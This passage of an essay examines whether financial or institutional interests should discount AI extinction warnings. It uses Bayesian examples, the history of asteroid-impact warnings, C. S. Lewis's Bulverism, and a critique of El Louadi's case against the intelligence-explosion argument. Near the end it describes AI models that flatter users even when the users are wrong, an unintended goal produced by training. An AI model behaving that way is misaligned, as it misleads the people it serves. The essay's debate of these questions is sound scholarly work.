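Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true. A speaker with little at stake would warn about 60 of the true claims and 180 of the 900 false ones, so 60 of his 240 warnings, or 25 percent, would be correct. Only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects how far a warning moves the reader. The speaker who loses by warning seldom speaks up, but he moves the reader furthest because he is six times as likely to warn when the claim is true as when it is false.

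Real people are hard to place in this table. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, which suggests he belongs in the bottom row, but his warning also made him well known. Judging by their companies' record, the executives belong somewhere in the middle.

Suppose the reader thought an executive had little at stake when he signed the warning, so she raised her estimate of the risk from 10 to 25 percent. A leaked memo then persuades her that he would have signed whatever the facts were. She should return to 10 percent, but not go lower, because his signature gives her no information in either direction.

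One exception to this rule arises if her 10 percent itself came from people with a stake in the matter. If she got it from magazine articles that relied on AI executives, and would otherwise have said 4 percent, then discounting the executives should take her back to 4 percent.

A speaker may also be anti-reliable in Klement's sense. For example, an executive might conceal a real danger for fear of regulators, but invent one to make a feeble product look powerful. If the probability that he would warn is 0.3 when the danger is real and 0.6 when it isn't, his warning should lower a reader's estimate of the probability of danger from 10 percent to about 5. Some critics seem to have an executive like this in mind. They would need to show that he stays silent when the danger is real, not just that he profits from warning.

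Experts also disagree in public, and discrediting only one of them can skew a reader's estimate. Suppose one scientist warns and another reassures, and the reader treats their statements as equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so her estimate stays at 10 percent. If she then learns that the first scientist would have issued the warning whether or not the danger was real, only the reassurance still counts, and with the ratio of three from the third row of the table, her estimate should fall to about 4 percent. If the reassuring scientist also said what suited his employer, her estimate should return to 10 percent. Bloor's impartiality tenet, under which sociologists should explain true and false beliefs alike, helps guard against checking only one scientist's motives.

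The number of signatures matters less than it may seem. Two independent speakers with little at stake would raise the reader's estimate from 10 to 50 percent. If the second signed only because the first had, the estimate should rise only to 25 percent. An analyst who traces shared employers, funders and training programmes can therefore help readers judge how many independent opinions a long list contains.

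### Asteroids and weapons designers

In the early 1980s the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, presented evidence that an asteroid or comet impact had caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. A few astronomers began to warn that it could happen again, and weapons scientists took an interest. Felicity Mellor, who studies how scientists communicate, examined this alliance in 2007 and described meetings between asteroid researchers and people from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's "Star Wars" programme for shooting down missiles. She argued that stories in which technology saves the world drew the astronomers towards military solutions.

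In *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth*, the planetary scientist David Morrison recalls that the physicist Edward Teller saw the asteroid threat as a reason to build bigger nuclear bombs and wanted to test nuclear defences. The astronomer Carl Sagan saw it as a reason to explore space. The two men had fought bitterly over nuclear winter and the Star Wars missile defence programme, yet both thought that the asteroid danger was real and that a survey of the sky should come first. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each had something to gain from it. Morrison had an interest too, since he worked on asteroid hazards for NASA.

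Weapons laboratories stood to gain from warnings about asteroid impacts, but the danger is real. Sagan and Ostro estimated in the 1990s that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. According to Morrison (2005), an impact large enough to cause mass starvation worldwide happens once or twice in a million years on average, a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 5,000 per century. ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) reports 42,832 known near-Earth asteroids. The agency's list of objects with some chance of hitting the planet, usually a very small one, has 2,195 entries. A sociologist who had dismissed the warnings in 1993 because of the laboratories' interest would have been wrong.

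Asteroid researchers also withdraw warnings. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) discusses asteroid 2024 YR4, which at first had a 1.3 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. After more observations, astronomers announced that it would miss. In 2021 they used radar to rule out the last possible collisions with the asteroid Apophis, and ESA took it off its risk list. Researchers who wanted only attention or money would have had little reason to withdraw these warnings. By Bayes' rule, since asteroid researchers are unlikely to keep warning of a danger that isn't real, their remaining warnings deserve more weight.

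Mellor's analysis is more useful for judging what to do about asteroids. Teller's interest in bombs is no evidence about the paths of asteroids, but it is a good reason to be careful with his advice to test nuclear weapons in space. Sagan feared that anyone who learned to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The dispute continued after both men had died, and Scientific American described a later NASA report on deflecting asteroids as a counterargument to abolishing nuclear weapons. In September 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, so bombs are not the only method (*How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, Issues in Science and Technology).

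The comparison with AI is limited because an astronomer in any country can measure an asteroid's path, but nobody can yet calculate what a superintelligent machine would do. One case is also too little to estimate how often people who stand to benefit from a claim are right. Tobacco companies stood to benefit from their claims about cigarettes too, and they were wrong. A reliable estimate would require collecting many such claims and counting how many turned out to be true.

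### Why ask about motives at all?

Most people can't assess the extinction argument, just as they can't check a climate model. Barnes and colleagues cite the psychologists Rainer Bromme and Susan Goldman, who think that laypeople may have to decide whom to trust before they can decide what is true. This is the best reason for studying the interests behind extinction warnings, since a layperson has to treat experts' claims as testimony. But she needs to look at the interests on both sides, and at competence as well as money. Barnes and colleagues also cite a finding that 91 percent of anti-vaccine websites allege conflicts of interest in medicine. Vaccine makers do profit from vaccines, but the vaccines work, so a parent who considered only the profits would leave her child unprotected.

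Nobody has time to study every prediction of doom, and a speaker's financial interest is a quick sign that a prediction may not be worth reading. This is a reasonable way to choose what to read first, but how much time a claim deserves also depends on what would follow if it were true. A shopper loses little by ignoring a salesman's praise of a vacuum cleaner. A reader who discounts every executive's warning and still puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent has a strong reason to keep reading. Lack of time is also a weaker excuse for a scholar who has written a book about AI than for a general reader.

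Sound arguments can still mislead if interests have determined which questions people ask. Suppose a laboratory runs twenty tests of a model and publishes only the most alarming result. Even if that result is accurate, it would give a reader a false impression of the model, so she should give it less weight until she sees the other nineteen. But an analyst who merely suspects that there are unpublished results doesn't know what they contain. Someone should also pay researchers to look for reasons why AI might be safe, because otherwise that question may go unasked.

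The last reason is the hardest for defenders of the extinction argument to answer, because some of the argument's premises rest on expert judgement, including the premise that people can build a vastly superior machine in the not-too-distant future. A reader cannot check this herself, so she relies on forecasts, often from people who work at AI companies. Suppose she gives an 80 percent chance that such a machine is possible, a 50 percent chance that people will build it soon if it is possible, and a 30 percent chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, which multiply to 12 percent. If the 50 percent came from executives' forecasts, and she would have said 20 percent without them, disregarding those forecasts lowers the total to about 5 percent.

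Here evidence about interests does weaken the argument, because the argument includes testimony. A critic who reasons this way has to say which premise depends on whose word. Executives' finances have no bearing on the claim that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, which is for philosophers and computer scientists to debate. Even the forecasts don't always have to be taken on trust, because anyone can compare earlier ones with what happened.

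### The charge of evasion

Yudkowsky, Soares and Häggström accuse critics of changing the subject from machines to people. The novelist C. S. Lewis made fun of the same habit in a 1941 essay. He invented a boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who discovers that he never needs to show his opponents are wrong if he can explain how they came to be so silly. Lewis wanted people to show that a belief is mistaken before they explain why anyone holds it.

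The charge that critics attack motives instead of answering the argument is fair against some texts, but not against the critics as a group. Ryan Calo, Thorstad and the Noema essay on the "illusion" of existential risk all dispute the argument itself. Critics also don't always need to refute an argument. The 2023 statement offers only its signatories' authority, so showing that this authority is weak is enough to answer it. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives reasons, and a critic has to answer them.

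A reader can test whether an author has substituted motives for a refutation by crossing out every sentence about motives and seeing what remains. Much remains in El Louadi's paper, which calls the extinction thesis an ideological distraction. He examines a version of the extinction argument that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. According to the argument, this intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence, which would lead to lethal misalignment. El Louadi compares each step with what happened between 2023 and 2025.

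On the intelligence explosion, he reports that no system had improved itself for long without human help, and that people had made every major design advance. This was relevant evidence when he wrote. His two graphs are much weaker. One is supposed to show that AI has progressed smoothly, without the sudden acceleration that Good's idea implies. But he calculated the line he calls "observed", using a known formula to work out how much models should have improved given the growth in computing power. It would look smooth even if the real systems had improved suddenly. The other graph shows yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. By 2025 the best models were already scoring about 90 percent, so they had no room to gain 16 points.

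He also thinks that sixty years without an explosion should make people more sceptical. By Bayes' rule, that depends on how likely an explosion would have been by now if Good was right. For most of those years computers were far too weak to design anything like themselves, so we would expect no explosion whether or not he was right. The years since 2023 are more informative, but there are few of them.

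For the second link, El Louadi describes the models of 2025 as narrow and without strategic awareness. "Narrow" is out of date, since GPT-6 Astra has now helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Relying on a record that stops in November 2025 is also risky, because METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up since then. El Louadi calls his verdict unambiguous, but admits that his data can't rule out a later acceleration.

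He argues that serious misalignment failures have become much rarer with standard techniques, which is evidence against the claim that the problem must become unmanageable. He also says that sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users even when the users are wrong, shows deference rather than a pursuit of power. A safety researcher would reply that the developers wanted honest answers, but training produced a system with a goal nobody intended, which was to please users. This is a mild failure of the kind that the extinction argument describes.

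Häggström's version of the argument doesn't mention an intelligence explosion. His premises could all be true even if El Louadi were right about Good, because human engineers could slowly build a machine far more capable than people and fail to align it. To answer Häggström, El Louadi would have to rely on his own claims about capability and misalignment.

These strengths and weaknesses have nothing to do with surveillance, the concentration of computing power or who gains from fear. El Louadi's account of ideology may help to explain why people still believe in the danger if his technical case succeeds. If that case fails, extinction warnings may be both true and used by companies to distract the public.
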